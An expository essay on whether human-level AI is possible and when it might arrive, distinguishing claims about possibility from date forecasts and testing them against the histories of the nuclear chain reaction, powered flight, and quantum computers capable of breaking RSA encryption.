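# Whether Human-Level AI Is Possible and When It Might Arrive: What Science Can Establish About Each

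## Claims about what is possible and claims about when

Human-level artificial intelligence, which many writers call artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that matches people at most or all cognitive tasks. People in research, business and politics ask whether such a system can exist at all and when someone will build it. Some people hold that science can already state as a fact that human-level AI is possible, but that any date for it is only a forecast, because nobody has a tested science of predicting when inventions will arrive. Eight cases can test that view. Three come from other technologies whose outcomes or forecast records can be checked (the nuclear chain reaction, quantum computers that could break encryption, and solar panels). The other five come from the argument over AI itself. The test first requires some definitions, because "possible" has several meanings and people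 often switch between them without noticing.

### Four sentences about AI

People say all of the following about human-level AI, sometimes in one breath.

| Sentence | Kind of claim | What bears on it | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No physical law forbids it" | A claim about what the world allows, with no date | Physics, and any existing thing of the same kind | A sound argument from the laws of physics that no such system can exist |
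| "It might exist by 2030" | A claim about what the speaker cannot rule out | The state of knowledge today | Knowledge, available today, that excludes arrival by 2030 |
| "It will be built" | A forecast of eventual arrival | Physics, and also money, motives and future decisions | A proof of impossibility, or a permanent end to the attempt |
| "There is a 50% chance by 2047" | A date forecast | Trends, expert judgment, the forecaster's record | No single outcome; only a poor record over many forecasts |

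Whether a claim includes a year is not a reliable way to tell if it is a forecast or a claim about what is possible. Someone who says "human-level AI might exist by 2030" usually means only that nothing they know rules it out. If 2030 comes without such a system, they can still maintain that it might have existed by then. "Human-level AI will be built" is a forecast even without a year, because it is about what people will do.

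If a forecaster gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, whether it arrives by then will not prove the forecast right or wrong. Only a long series of forecasts can show whether events the forecaster gives a 50% chance happen about half the time. This match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration, and it is hard to measure for an event that can happen only once.

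### Two meanings of "possible"

The philosophers of science Ylwa Sjölin Wirling and Till Grüne-Yanoff distinguish two notions of possibility in scientific work. Something is objectively possible if the world allows it, regardless of what anyone knows, and epistemically possible if present knowledge does not rule it out. Their example is life on Mars. A person who knows little about the planet can truthfully say that there may be life there, because nothing she knows excludes it. But whether Mars can support life depends on its water, chemistry and temperature. If conditions there make life impossible, then "life can exist on Mars" was always false, even though it was appropriate for her to say "may" until the evidence came in. Something can also be objectively possible but not epistemically possible, as life would be on a planet that a complete survey had found to be hospitable but empty.

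Being unable to rule out human-level AI does not establish that it can happen, because the less a person knows, the less she can rule out. So when people call the possibility of human-level AI a scientific fact, they must mean something more than that we cannot rule it out.

Philosophers disagree about how much an epistemic possibility should require beyond ignorance. *Epistemic possibilities in climate science* (Katzav, 2023) describes several proposals. The weakest counts a statement as possible if nobody knows it to be false. A stricter version adds that further practicable investigation would not show it to be false. Other philosophers require the available evidence to lend the statement at least slight support. Katzav proposes that a statement is possible if nobody knows it to be false and it is consistent with at least approximate knowledge of the basic way things are in its domain,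 including the laws or mechanisms at work there. He argues that people's reasoning becomes less useful the more they take into account possibilities that could never become actual.

In one of his examples, DeConto and Pollard argued in 2016 that the Antarctic may add more than a metre to sea level by 2100. They based this on a model of how it could happen, not just on the fact that nobody had ruled it out. In the model, floating ice shelves disappear, the tall cliffs behind them collapse, and the collapse exposes further cliffs. By the same standard, someone who says that human-level AI might exist by 2030 should explain how known methods, or something near them, could produce it by then.

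The most direct evidence that something is objectively possible is that it already exists. If it does not exist yet, its possibility has to be argued for indirectly. Sjölin Wirling, in *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*, defends one way of doing this, in which scientists study a model that resembles the real target in the relevant respects and learn from what happens in the model what could happen in the target. Arguments that human-level AI is possible use the human brain in a similar way. The brain is a physical thing with human-level intelligence, and people disagree about which of its similarities to a computer are relevant.

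### From physical law to a calendar date

Several further claims lie between "no law of physics forbids human-level AI" and a prediction of the year it will arrive. On the standard view, something is physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of physics. Gyenis (2025), in *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility*, argues that the philosopher John Norton's notions of possibility handle counterintuitive cases better and are closer to the intuitions of practising physicists. The difference probably matters little for a machine made of ordinary matter.

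Feasibility is possibility within stated limits of money, energy, time and know-how. A computer the size of the Moon might break no law of physics and still be beyond anyone's ability to build. But feasibility is still a question about the world. Williamson's *Modal Science* classes both physical possibility and immediate practical possibility as objective rather than epistemic. People can therefore be wrong about what is feasible, just as they can be wrong about physics, and not yet knowing how to do something leaves open whether anyone could do it.

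Something can be feasible and still never be built. Ben Landau-Taylor's essay *Against AGI Timelines* gives the example of early spaceflight theorists, who drew up many designs that nobody has built. A critic in the comments answered that some of those machines would have consumed a superpower's entire output with no return on the investment, and that people knew this at the time. That is a fair reply, but it supports the general point. Cost and motive separated the rockets that flew from the ones that stayed on paper, and nobody could have told them apart from physics alone. The claim that human-level AI will be built is therefore a forecast that depends on premises about people, which may be very plausible: that someone will want it enough to pay for it, that no government will stop everyone who tries, and that the civilisation doing the work will last.

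Writers on both sides of the debate have presented forecasts as more certain than they are. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes how the inventor Ray Kurzweil appeals to a "law of accelerating returns", an exponential trend in technological progress, as proof that the Singularity is inevitable and coming soon. (The Singularity is the point past which technology transforms human life beyond recognition.) But an exponential trend is a pattern in past data, not a law of physics that constrains what can happen, and extending it assumes that whatever produced the pattern will continue to do so. An essay titled *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* is equally categorical in the other direction, though it gives a date on which its claim can be checked. One reader responded to the discussion by offering bets of up to $10,000 against short timelines. Such bets make sense because a forecast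 with a date can be proved wrong when that date arrives, whereas the claim that human-level AI is possible isn't refuted merely because it hasn't been built yet.

A date is the most demanding of these claims because it depends on every remaining obstacle and how long each will take to overcome. One well-understood fact can be enough to show that something is possible, but ignorance about one obstacle can make a whole timeline unreliable. Some obstacles may also be missing ideas. *Views on when AGI comes* describes a "conceptual AGI" view, on which humanity first makes AGI by combining some set of significant ideas about intelligence, with insights that have to come one after another. The view leaves open whether people already have enough of these ideas, but the essay claims, though not very strongly, that they do not. If that is right, the date depends on discoveries that nobody can fully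 describe in advance, because a full description would already be the discovery.

### Certainty, probability and bare possibility

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished certainty, risk and uncertainty. The philosopher Gregor Betz, in *What's the worst case?* (2010), reads these as three kinds of foreknowledge. Foreknowledge is deterministic when people can say what will happen, probabilistic when they can attach reliable probabilities to the outcomes, and possibilistic when they can only separate what may happen from what cannot.

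In *What's the worst case?* (Curry, 2019), the climate scientist Judith Curry writes that more carbon dioxide is certain to act to warm the planet. Researchers can give meaningful probabilities for how much hurricane intensity will increase with a given rise in sea-surface temperature, but nobody had tried to assign probabilities to the path of greenhouse gas emissions over this century. Emissions depend on what governments, firms and households decide to do. The arrival of human-level AI does too, which is a reason to suspect that predicting its date is more like predicting emissions than predicting hurricane intensity.

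Whether scientists should give up probabilities in such cases is disputed. One can read a climate model's result as information about how probable that result is in the real world, or only as a sign that it is a "real possibility". Dethier (2023), in *Against Possibilist Interpretations of Climate Models*, opposes the second reading. As his opponent Katzav reports the argument, Dethier holds that a model is not unreliable merely because it is simplified, and that the best model available may be the right one to rely on. Katzav replies, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, that he objects to a different problem. Researchers usually have no reliable way to work out what a model's past successes and failures imply for its uncertain predictions, because the models are both the main tool for making quantitative judgments about the climate and the thing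 being examined.

His example is the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. Models from around 2010 could simulate its collapse in this century only with about ten times as much fresh water as had caused past collapses, by the best estimates. This flaw clearly mattered, but no one had a well-supported estimate of how much it changed the predictions.

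The difficulty should be worse for AI dates. Climate modellers have well-tested physics and long observational records, while a forecaster who extends an AI trend to a system nobody has yet seen has much less basis for judging how far the trend's past fit carries over. Still, anyone can state the odds at which she would bet, however little she knows. One commenter on Landau-Taylor's essay defends doing this for AI, arguing that there is no default distribution over dates that a forecaster would need special confidence to depart from, and that the arguments for long timelines are as sketchy as those for short ones. That seems right, provided that the audience takes a figure such as "50% by 2047" as a report of someone's belief and not as a measured frequency.

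In *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, Betz (2016) warns against probabilistic fallacies, which people commit when they quantify uncertainty illegitimately, and possibilistic fallacies, which they commit when they overlook relevant possibilities or understate their range. A person who drops the percentages because they are unfounded, and then plans as if nothing will happen for decades, avoids a probabilistic fallacy but commits a possibilistic one.

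### Who has to prove it?

If scientists can sometimes say only that something is possible, it matters when they may say so. Betz identified a dilemma about this in an earlier paper, *Varieties of Possibility* (Betz, 2009). Under the rule he terms modal inductivism, scientists may call something possible only once someone has shown that it is, while under modal falsificationism they may call it possible until someone refutes it. Curry describes the contrast as one of burden of proof, which falls on the person who asserts the possibility under inductivism and on the person who denies it under falsificationism. Used alone, each rule has a drawback, since inductivists will miss genuine surprises and falsificationists have to admit every scenario that no one has yet bothered to refute.

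According to Curry, Betz addresses this problem by separating verified possibilities, which someone has shown to be possible, from unverified ones, which someone has proposed but nobody has established or refuted. Verified possibilities are better established as knowledge, but unverified ones may be more informative for a risk manager because they often include the worst outcomes. Katzav objects that Betz's standard for verification is too strict, because it requires consistency with everything that anyone knows, and working scientists accept less.

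People arguing about AI use both falsificationism and inductivism, usually without saying so. Those who say "Prove that it can't happen by 2030" are using falsificationism. Those who say "Show me one and I'll believe it's possible" are using the strictest form of inductivism, which would have ruled out every invention until it worked. For the view under test, the burden of proof has to fall on the person making the claim, because a claim does not become a fact when others fail to refute it. Someone deciding on precautions can reasonably act on a claim that has not been established as fact.

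Curry grades outcomes on a scale from "strongly verified possibility" down to "impossible", and she notes that a high place on the scale does not mean a high probability. Proof that human-level AI is possible would therefore leave open whether it is probable this century.

### What "factual" can mean

Scientific findings are always open to revision. The philosopher Karl Popper tried to explain the rationality of science without appealing to induction, which is reasoning from evidence to conclusions that go beyond it. In *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, Norton (2024) argues that this attempt had to fail because science is "ineliminably an inductive enterprise". He points to the US National Academy of Sciences and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, both of which defend their findings with sustained inductive reasoning.

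A claim is factual when the evidence for it is strong enough that specialists can treat it as settled, while still being able to say what would unsettle it. The warming effect of carbon dioxide meets that standard. Claims about what is possible can meet it too, and so can claims about dates. Astronomers can predict eclipses decades ahead because they have a well-tested theory that connects the present positions of the Sun, Moon and Earth with their future ones. The objection to AI timelines is only that no comparable theory connects the present state of a technology with the year it will be completed. The record of technological forecasting can support or contradict that objection.

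### Easy calls, hard calls

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that AI beyond human ability would be lethal to humanity, give the best-known recent version of the view that one can predict a technology without knowing when it will arrive. On the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It*, under the heading "When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?", they write that "there are easy calls and hard calls" and do not claim to be able to make the hard ones, such as exactly when dangerous AI will appear. Their example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who foresaw nuclear chain reactions but could not have told anyone in 1939 that the first bomb would be ready in six years. They add that not knowing the date doesn't justify assuming it is far off, and that people who wait to know it before acting may never act.

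Their companion example is powered flight. In October 1903 the *New York Times* estimated that mathematicians and mechanicians might need between one million and ten million years to build a working flying machine. The Wright brothers flew about two months later. The usual telling doesn't bring out that the newspaper was right about the possibility, though far off about the date. It reasoned from birds, which show that flight is possible, and allowed that a machine might fly in the end.

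One embarrassing forecast shows little about forecasting in general, though, and people remember it because it failed. Most of the examples Yudkowsky and Soares choose are also of progress that came sooner than experts expected. It is easy to find cases where progress came later. *The AI Progress Paradox* cites self-driving cars, which improved rapidly but still took longer to complete than a long series of predictions had claimed. Together, these cases are evidence that dates are hard to predict, but not that progress usually comes earlier than people expect.

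Landau-Taylor makes a stronger claim about dates than Yudkowsky and Soares do. He writes, "The history of technology development shows that you can't time things like this." He also criticises forecasters who assume the remaining distance is short because they personally cannot think of obstacles. A commenter replied that the essay makes a solid case against certainty about timelines, but no case against attempting them or taking a spread of dates seriously. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anyone can say *exactly* when, which is compatible with useful knowledge of the decade, whereas Landau-Taylor's sentence, read literally, rules out such knowledge. A single technology whose arrival or price people forecast well, by a method they could have justified beforehand, would therefore count against his claim but not theirs.

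The "easy call" that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, knowing that a technology "is coming", is a forecast of eventual arrival, which is a larger claim than possibility. They also refer to smarter-than-human AI, which is a higher bar than human-level AI. Someone could accept on scientific grounds that human-level AI is possible and still regard both further claims as unproven.

### What counts as human-level

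The definition at the start, AI that matches people at most or all cognitive tasks, covers milestones that may be far apart. AI may match people at most tasks a few years, or decades, before it matches them at all tasks. The definition also doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an ordinary adult or the best specialist in each field, or whether a system must do the tasks more cheaply than a person or can do them at any price.

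These choices change the question of possibility. The human brain shows that a physical thing can have the abilities of one person, but no person equals the best lawyer, the best mathematician and the best novelist at once. A single system that did so may well be possible, but the case for it needs a further argument. A condition about cost changes the question more deeply, from whether the system is physically possible to whether it is feasible.

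The effect is even larger for dates. *The AI Progress Paradox* describes how AI has mastered one challenge after another, from image recognition to essay writing to the bar exam. Each success has widened people's understanding of what "human-level AI" would involve, so the goal seems to move away almost as fast as the field approaches it. Whether people are shifting the goalposts or learning what intelligence consists of, two forecasters who use the same term ten years apart may be predicting different events. People sometimes disagree even about which abilities machines already have. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, the *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that scientists had no hard evidence that current technology could recognise irony, months after research had found that AI systems often could.

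Human-level AI is also not always the event that matters. *Views on when AGI comes* describes a hypothetical, fairly narrow system that searches through arrangements of atoms and discovers how to manufacture things with atomic precision. Such a system could transform or endanger the world without having general intelligence. Someone mainly concerned about danger could therefore predict the date of AGI correctly and still expect the danger too late.

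### The questions for each case

The same four questions apply to each of the eight cases. What did people claim, and was it a claim about physics, feasibility, eventual arrival or a date? What evidence did they have at the time? What finding would have shown them to be wrong, and could anyone have obtained it before the event? What happened? The last question has a complete answer in Szilard's case but only a partial one so far for human-level AI, so assessing the AI case depends more on the first three.

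## The nuclear chain reaction, 1933 to 1945

Long before the first reactor, physicists knew that atoms contain enormous amounts of energy, because radium gives off heat year after year without fuel. In 1904 Ernest Rutherford, later the world's leading nuclear physicist, wrote that a small quantity of matter would yield an enormous amount of energy if the rate at which radioactive elements disintegrate could be controlled. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces the debate that followed. The chemist Frederick Soddy, Rutherford's former colleague, pointed out the obstacle. In a chemical explosive, the part that has reacted sets off the rest, but a radioactive atom that breaks up does not cause another to do so.

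### What Rutherford denied

On 11 September 1933 Rutherford told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that hopes of power from splitting atoms were "moonshine". How wrong he was depends on his exact words, which differ between surviving versions. *Atomic Transmutation*, the 1933 report in *Nature*, calls such expectations "the merest moonshine", without qualification. Badash and colleagues quote a narrower version, in which Rutherford dismisses anyone who says that people can use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". In A. S. Eve's 1939 biography, he says that scientists cannot control atomic energy to any commercially valuable extent and are "not likely ever to be able to do so". The narrower version was correct about what was feasible in 1933, but Eve's version is a forecast about all future time, and it was wrong.

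Rutherford had good evidence for the narrow claim. In 1932 John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton, who worked in his laboratory, had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released a lot of energy, but so few of the protons hit a nucleus that accelerating them all took far more energy than the splits released.

Around 1919, he had also reassured a friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible, it would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet". That argument rules out only reactions that could start in materials as they occur in nature, not those that need materials people have first purified and assembled.

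### What Szilard had in 1933

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech in the London newspapers. In *Reminiscences* (1968), which his editors transcribed from tapes he made decades later, Szilard says the idea came to him as he crossed a street. If some element splits when a neutron hits it and emits two neutrons for each one it absorbs, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. He did not know which element might do this or what experiments could identify it.

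The conditional statement was sound, and little more than arithmetic. But Szilard had no evidence that any such element existed. He couldn't rule it out, so in 1933 its existence was an epistemic possibility.

His guesses about the element were wrong. He suspected beryllium because, according to the published masses, its nucleus was heavy enough to break into two other particles and a neutron, and he thought a neutron might trigger this. But beryllium is stable, and the physicist Hans Bethe later discovered that the published mass of helium was wrong.

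Szilard began filing British patent applications in March 1934. An early application included the idea of a critical size and named uranium and thorium as elements that might break up and release energy. He named them only because they were already known to be radioactive. The worked example in the final patent was a chain that alternated between carbon and beryllium. It depended on a neutral particle with twice the neutron's mass, which nobody had shown to exist. Szilard assigned this patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

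Szilard's correspondence with the General Electric Company (1934) shows what he thought at the time, whereas a recollection recorded decades later may make events seem tidier than they were. In March 1934 he sent Sir Hugo Hirst some pages from H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, which describes atomic power and atomic bombs. He wrote that the physicists had conclusive arguments that nobody could *at present* create new sources of energy for industry, but that he was "not so sure whether they do not miss the point". They had shown that one method wasted energy, but a different method might not.

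Szilard's claim was testable. He wanted to hire someone to test all ninety-two elements and asked the chemist Chaim Weizmann for £2,000, which Weizmann could not raise. According to Physics Today (1976), Szilard then studied various elements himself and had not quite reached uranium when he heard that others had split it. A physicist who doubted him in 1934 was reasonable, since Szilard could not name an element that worked. But the question was important enough, and the test cheap enough, that somebody should have paid for it.

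### The multiplication factor

Whether a chain reaction grows or dies out depends on the multiplication factor, *k*, which is the average number of neutrons from one fission (the splitting of a nucleus) that cause another fission. A reaction that begins with N fissions has N × *k*ⁿ fissions *n* generations later.

Suppose that 100 fissions release 250 neutrons. The surrounding material absorbs 130 of these without fission, and 25 escape through the surface. The other 95 cause new fissions, so *k* is 0.95. Ten generations later there are only about 60 fissions per generation, and the reaction is dying out. Now suppose that purer materials absorb only 115 neutrons. This leaves 110 to cause fissions, so *k* is 1.1. After ten generations there are about 260 fissions per generation, and after a hundred there are about 1.4 million.

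A small change in neutron losses can therefore determine whether the chain reaction sustains itself. Neutrons escape through the surface, and a larger lump has less surface for its volume, so it loses a smaller share of them. The critical mass is the mass at which *k* reaches 1.

### From fission to a measured surplus

At the end of 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Frisch (1939), in *Physical Evidence for the Division of Heavy Nuclei under Neutron Bombardment*, described the uranium nucleus as dividing in two like a droplet. Physicists had estimated the energy released at about 200 million electronvolts per nucleus, both from the mass lost and from the electrical repulsion between the two halves.

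That settled the question of energy, but not whether the reaction could spread. A physicist interviewed for Web of Stories recalls that at the very end of January 1939 nobody knew whether fission released additional neutrons. Szilard recalled that Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten per cent, and Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

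By March 1939, two groups at Columbia and one in France had found that uranium released about two neutrons for each one it absorbed, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, part of a US government history of the bomb project. That summer, Anderson, Fermi and Szilard made a more careful measurement, described in *Neutron Production and Absorption in Uranium* (1939). They placed a neutron source in a tank containing 540 litres of manganese solution. Manganese becomes radioactive in proportion to the number of slow neutrons present, so they could compare neutron numbers by stirring the solution and measuring its radioactivity. They surrounded the source with 52 cans, which they left empty in some runs and filled with a total of about 200 kilograms of uranium oxide in others.

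The radioactivity was about ten per cent higher with the uranium than without it. The uranium had absorbed about half of the source's neutrons, so the net gain per absorbed neutron was 0.10 ÷ 0.50, or 0.2. The uranium therefore emitted about 1.2 neutrons for each one it absorbed. The experimenters raised this figure to perhaps 1.5, to allow for neutrons that uranium had captured at higher energies without emitting new ones.

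They concluded that a chain reaction could be maintained if the neutrons were slowed down without many being absorbed, and uranium then absorbed most of the slow ones. They were still unsure whether ordinary water could be used to slow the neutrons, because its hydrogen also absorbs them.

These measurements best mark the point at which the chain reaction went from "not ruled out" to "shown to be possible." In 1933 Szilard's idea depended on an unknown element with an unknown property. By August 1939 the element was uranium, three teams had measured the property, and the remaining "if" concerned a substance for slowing neutrons, whose absorption physicists could measure in a laboratory. They had good evidence that a chain reaction could work before they began the large project of building the first atomic pile at the University of Chicago. Anyone who requires a working example would choose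 a later date, 2 December 1942, when the pile sustained a chain reaction, as Anderson recounts from his own part in the work.

### From a chain reaction to a bomb

In early 1940, physicists had arguments that seemed to rule out an atomic bomb, even if a chain reaction was possible. Natural uranium is 99.3 per cent uranium-238, which absorbs so many neutrons that a block of the metal cannot sustain a chain reaction. Slowing the neutrons down helps, but it takes time. Frisch and Peierls (1940) calculated in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* that with slow neutrons each stage of the reaction's growth takes at least a ten-thousandth of a second. At that speed, the heat would burst the container before much uranium had split, so the explosion would be no stronger than one from ordinary explosives.

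Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at Birmingham, then considered a case that they thought others had overlooked. This was nearly pure uranium-235, the rare isotope (a variant of the same element with a different atomic weight), in which fast neutrons would cause fission without being slowed down. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Peierls had already published a general theory of critical mass in 1939, but had put no numbers into it. Now the two men did so:

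- They took 2.3 neutrons per fission from two independent measurements.
- They assumed a fission cross-section, the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron, of 10⁻²³ square centimetres. At the density of the metal, a neutron would then travel 2.6 centimetres on average before hitting a nucleus.
- The critical radius came out at 0.8 of that distance, or 2.1 centimetres, which corresponds to a mass of about 600 grams.
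- The number of neutrons would grow by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every four billionths of a second, fast enough to release much of the energy before the metal flew apart.

Nobody had measured how uranium-235 behaves with fast neutrons, and the calculated critical mass is very sensitive to the assumed cross-section. If the true cross-section is half as large, neutrons travel twice as far, the critical radius doubles and the critical mass rises eightfold. Frisch and Peierls called the critical size the only uncertainty, warned that a larger one would make the bomb harder to build, and explained that it could be determined with a small separated sample. Their figure was far too low, although *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges their analysis fundamentally sound.

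The memorandum did much to spur British work on the bomb. In July 1941 the MAUD Committee (1941), under Britain's Ministry of Aircraft Production, reported that a uranium bomb was practicable. Its members wrote that they had begun "with more skepticism than belief". They estimated that a bomb would need about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235 and explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. Frisch and Peierls had suggested about one kilogram of uranium-235. The committee acknowledged that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, because any bomb requires a critical mass. But it thought its estimate was very unlikely to be wrong enough to invalidate the conclusion.

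By mid-1941, four years before the first test on 16 July 1945, calculations supported the possibility of a bomb. This case was weaker than the one for the chain reaction, which rested on a measured surplus of neutrons. The amount of uranium in the proposed bomb rose elevenfold in sixteen months, but the conclusion that a bomb could work did not change. A predicted date would have had to change, because the time needed to produce the uranium depends directly on how much the bomb requires.

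### The dates people gave

Before the project became industrial, hardly anyone involved offered a date for a bomb. Badash and colleagues find that nuclear physicists in 1939 thought a weapon too distant to examine closely, and supposed that the next generation would build it if anyone did. For the MAUD Committee, however, Imperial Chemical Industries consulted an engineer at the electrical firm Metropolitan-Vickers and estimated that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, provided that no major and entirely unforeseen difficulty arose. The committee expected the firing mechanism to add no delay, since others could develop it in the meantime. In the last year of the war General Leslie Groves, who directed the American project, wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that he expected a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium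 into another, around 1 August 1945.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rutherford, 1933 (Eve's version) | Control of atomic energy on a commercially valuable scale is unlikely ever | Self-sustaining chain reaction in 1942 |
| Nuclear physicists, 1939 | A weapon, if any, is for the next generation | First test six years later |
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | Separating the uranium would take several months at best | First uranium bomb used almost five and a half years later |
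| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | Material for a first bomb by the end of 1943 | Uranium bomb used on 6 August 1945, about 19 months late |
| Groves, last year of the war | Gun-type bomb about 1 August 1945 | Used on 6 August 1945 |

Frisch and Peierls's "several months" was a minimum for one stage of the work, so the longer time the bomb took does not refute it. MAUD's estimate is the most informative entry. It allowed about 29 months, and the bomb took about 49, or 1.7 times as long. Part of the delay may not have been the engineers' fault, since their estimate was for a plant that Britain could begin at once. The committee had warned that any considerable delay in starting would postpone the weapon by an equal amount, and the Americans ended up building it, after a review of their own. The estimate was still useful, because a government at war learned from it that the bomb might arrive before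 the war ended, as it did. That counts against Landau-Taylor's claim that nobody can predict when technologies will arrive, though not against Yudkowsky and Soares's narrower claim.

Forecasts improved as the work became engineering, partly because a forecast made months before an event has less room to be wrong. But late forecasts could still fail. Groves had hoped to have an implosion bomb, which uses explosives to compress its core, by the late spring of 1945. The project needed this design because plutonium emits neutrons spontaneously, which would make a gun-type bomb fizzle. In the same memorandum, he reported that unsolved scientific difficulties had ended that hope. The project solved them soon afterwards and tested an implosion bomb in July. Groves could date the gun-type bomb well because its remaining steps were known, whereas implosion still depended on solving a problem that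 nobody had solved.

### Powered flight

People close to the work can also overestimate how long it will take. The Wright brothers first flew in December 1903. Yudkowsky and Soares write on the website of If Anyone Builds It that Wilbur Wright had predicted two years earlier that powered flight would take a thousand years, but they give no source. In another version, often quoted from a speech he gave in 1908, the figure is fifty years. The remark is good evidence that he was discouraged in 1901, but the two figures differ too much for it to be good evidence of any particular forecast, and even fifty years would have been far too long.

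The *New York Times* estimate of one to ten million years, from an article headed "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly", was more ridicule than forecast. In the passage that Yudkowsky and Soares reproduce, the writer supposes that evolution might take a thousand years to make a good flier of a bird with rudimentary wings, or ten thousand if the bird had none. He then moves to millions of years without any calculation, and adds the mocking condition that the inventors must first eliminate the relation between weight and strength in their materials. Wright, by contrast, knew the remaining problems in detail, but he was too pessimistic, while the engineers behind MAUD's date were too optimistic. Someone who heard either forecast at the time would have had reason to distrust the date, but no way to know whether it was too early or too late.

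## Quantum computers that could break encryption

Within six years of Szilard's idea, physicists had measured the neutron surplus it depended on. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor made a similar conditional claim, showing that a large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects much of the internet. Much more time has passed since then, but as far as anyone knows, nobody has built one. Even so, governments have ordered their agencies to replace that encryption by fixed dates.

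### What Shor's algorithm does

RSA, one of the most widely used encryption systems, depends on a public number N that is the product of two secret primes. Reading the encrypted messages requires the primes, which are much harder to recover from N than to multiply together. For a 2,048-bit N, which has 617 decimal digits, recovering the primes with the best known method on an ordinary computer would take about 2¹¹² operations, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026).

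Shor's algorithm replaces the search for factors with a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, one can start with another number, such as 7. Dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the pattern has a period of four. Half the period is two, so the next step uses 7², which leaves a remainder of 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. Larger numbers need a little more arithmetic at the end, and sometimes a second attempt with a different starting number.

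For a 617-digit number, the period can be hundreds of digits long, so no ordinary computer could find it by listing remainders. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a weighted combination of 0 and 1. It can put a row of qubits into a combination of all the exponents and compute all the remainders in one pass. Reading the qubits at this point would yield only one of the results, at random, which would not reveal the period. Shor's algorithm therefore first applies the quantum Fourier transform, which makes outcomes that do not fit the period cancel out and outcomes that fit it reinforce one another. An ordinary computer can then work out the period from the qubits' readout.

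The work Shor's algorithm needs to factor a number grows only as about the cube of the number's length. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) describes a construction that needs about 0.3n³ of its most demanding operations for an n-bit number, or nearly 3 billion for 2,048 bits. A variant of the algorithm breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main system in use.

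This mathematics, which assumes an ideal machine, proves that a device that can accurately perform billions of quantum operations can break RSA. It does not establish whether anyone can build one.

### The threshold theorem

Even on good hardware, about one in a thousand two-qubit operations goes wrong, which would mean millions of errors in a calculation with billions of steps. To protect against these errors, engineers spread the information of one "logical" qubit over many physical qubits and repeatedly check whether neighbouring qubits agree, without reading the information itself. They cannot keep backup copies because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state. However, the additional qubits and checks introduce errors of their own.

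*Quantum Error Correction* (2019), an introductory guide, states the threshold theorem, under which enlarging the code reduces the error rate of the logical qubit if the physical error rate is below a certain threshold. Engineers can then, in principle, make the logical error rate as small as they like by adding qubits, but if the physical error rate is above the threshold, adding qubits increases the logical error rate.

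The size of a code is measured by its distance, *d*, the smallest number of physical errors that can alter the stored information without leaving a trace. The surface code, which arranges qubits in a flat grid, uses 2*d*² − 1 physical qubits for each logical qubit. Its threshold is about 0.7 to 1.1 per cent, depending on the type of noise and the method of decoding, according to *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026). If *p* is the physical error rate and *p*ₜₕ the threshold, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to

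(*p* / *p*ₜₕ)^((*d* + 1)/2)

The exponent is the smallest number of errors that can make the correction fail. At distance 7 the code can repair any three errors, so it takes four to cause a failure, and four independent errors at once are much rarer than one. Each increase of two in the distance divides the logical error rate by *p*ₜₕ / *p*, which physicists call Λ (lambda). If physical errors occur at half the threshold rate, Λ is 2 and each step halves the logical error rate, but at twice the threshold rate each step doubles it. The scheme can work only if Λ is above 1, much as a chain reaction depends on whether its multiplication factor *k* is above or below 1.

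The theorem is proven, but its proofs assume that errors affect different qubits more or less independently, or at least that errors affecting many qubits together are rare. Physicists cannot prove mathematically that nature meets this condition, so they had to test it.

### Google's measurement

In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024), Google Quantum AI and collaborators reported the first clear demonstration of a surface code below the threshold. On a 105-qubit chip named Willow, they stored a logical qubit in codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 and ran up to 250 cycles of error correction. The logical error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 each time the distance increased by two (Λ = 2.14). At distance 7, the error rate was 0.143 per cent per cycle, and the logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit in the code.

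The formula gives the size of code that would reach one error in a million cycles on the same hardware:

- The error rate has to fall from 0.143 per cent to 0.0001 per cent, a factor of 1,430.
- Nine steps would divide it by 2.14⁹, or about 940, which is not enough. Ten steps would divide it by about 2,010.
- Ten steps of two take the distance from 7 to 27, and a distance-27 code needs 2 × 27² − 1 = 1,457 physical qubits.

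Google gives the same distance and number of qubits. But one error in a million cycles is far too many for breaking encryption. A cycle takes about 1.1 microseconds, so each logical qubit would fail about once a second in a calculation that lasts hours or days. Many applications need fewer than one error in ten billion cycles. By the same arithmetic, that would require a distance of 51 and about 5,200 physical qubits for each logical qubit.

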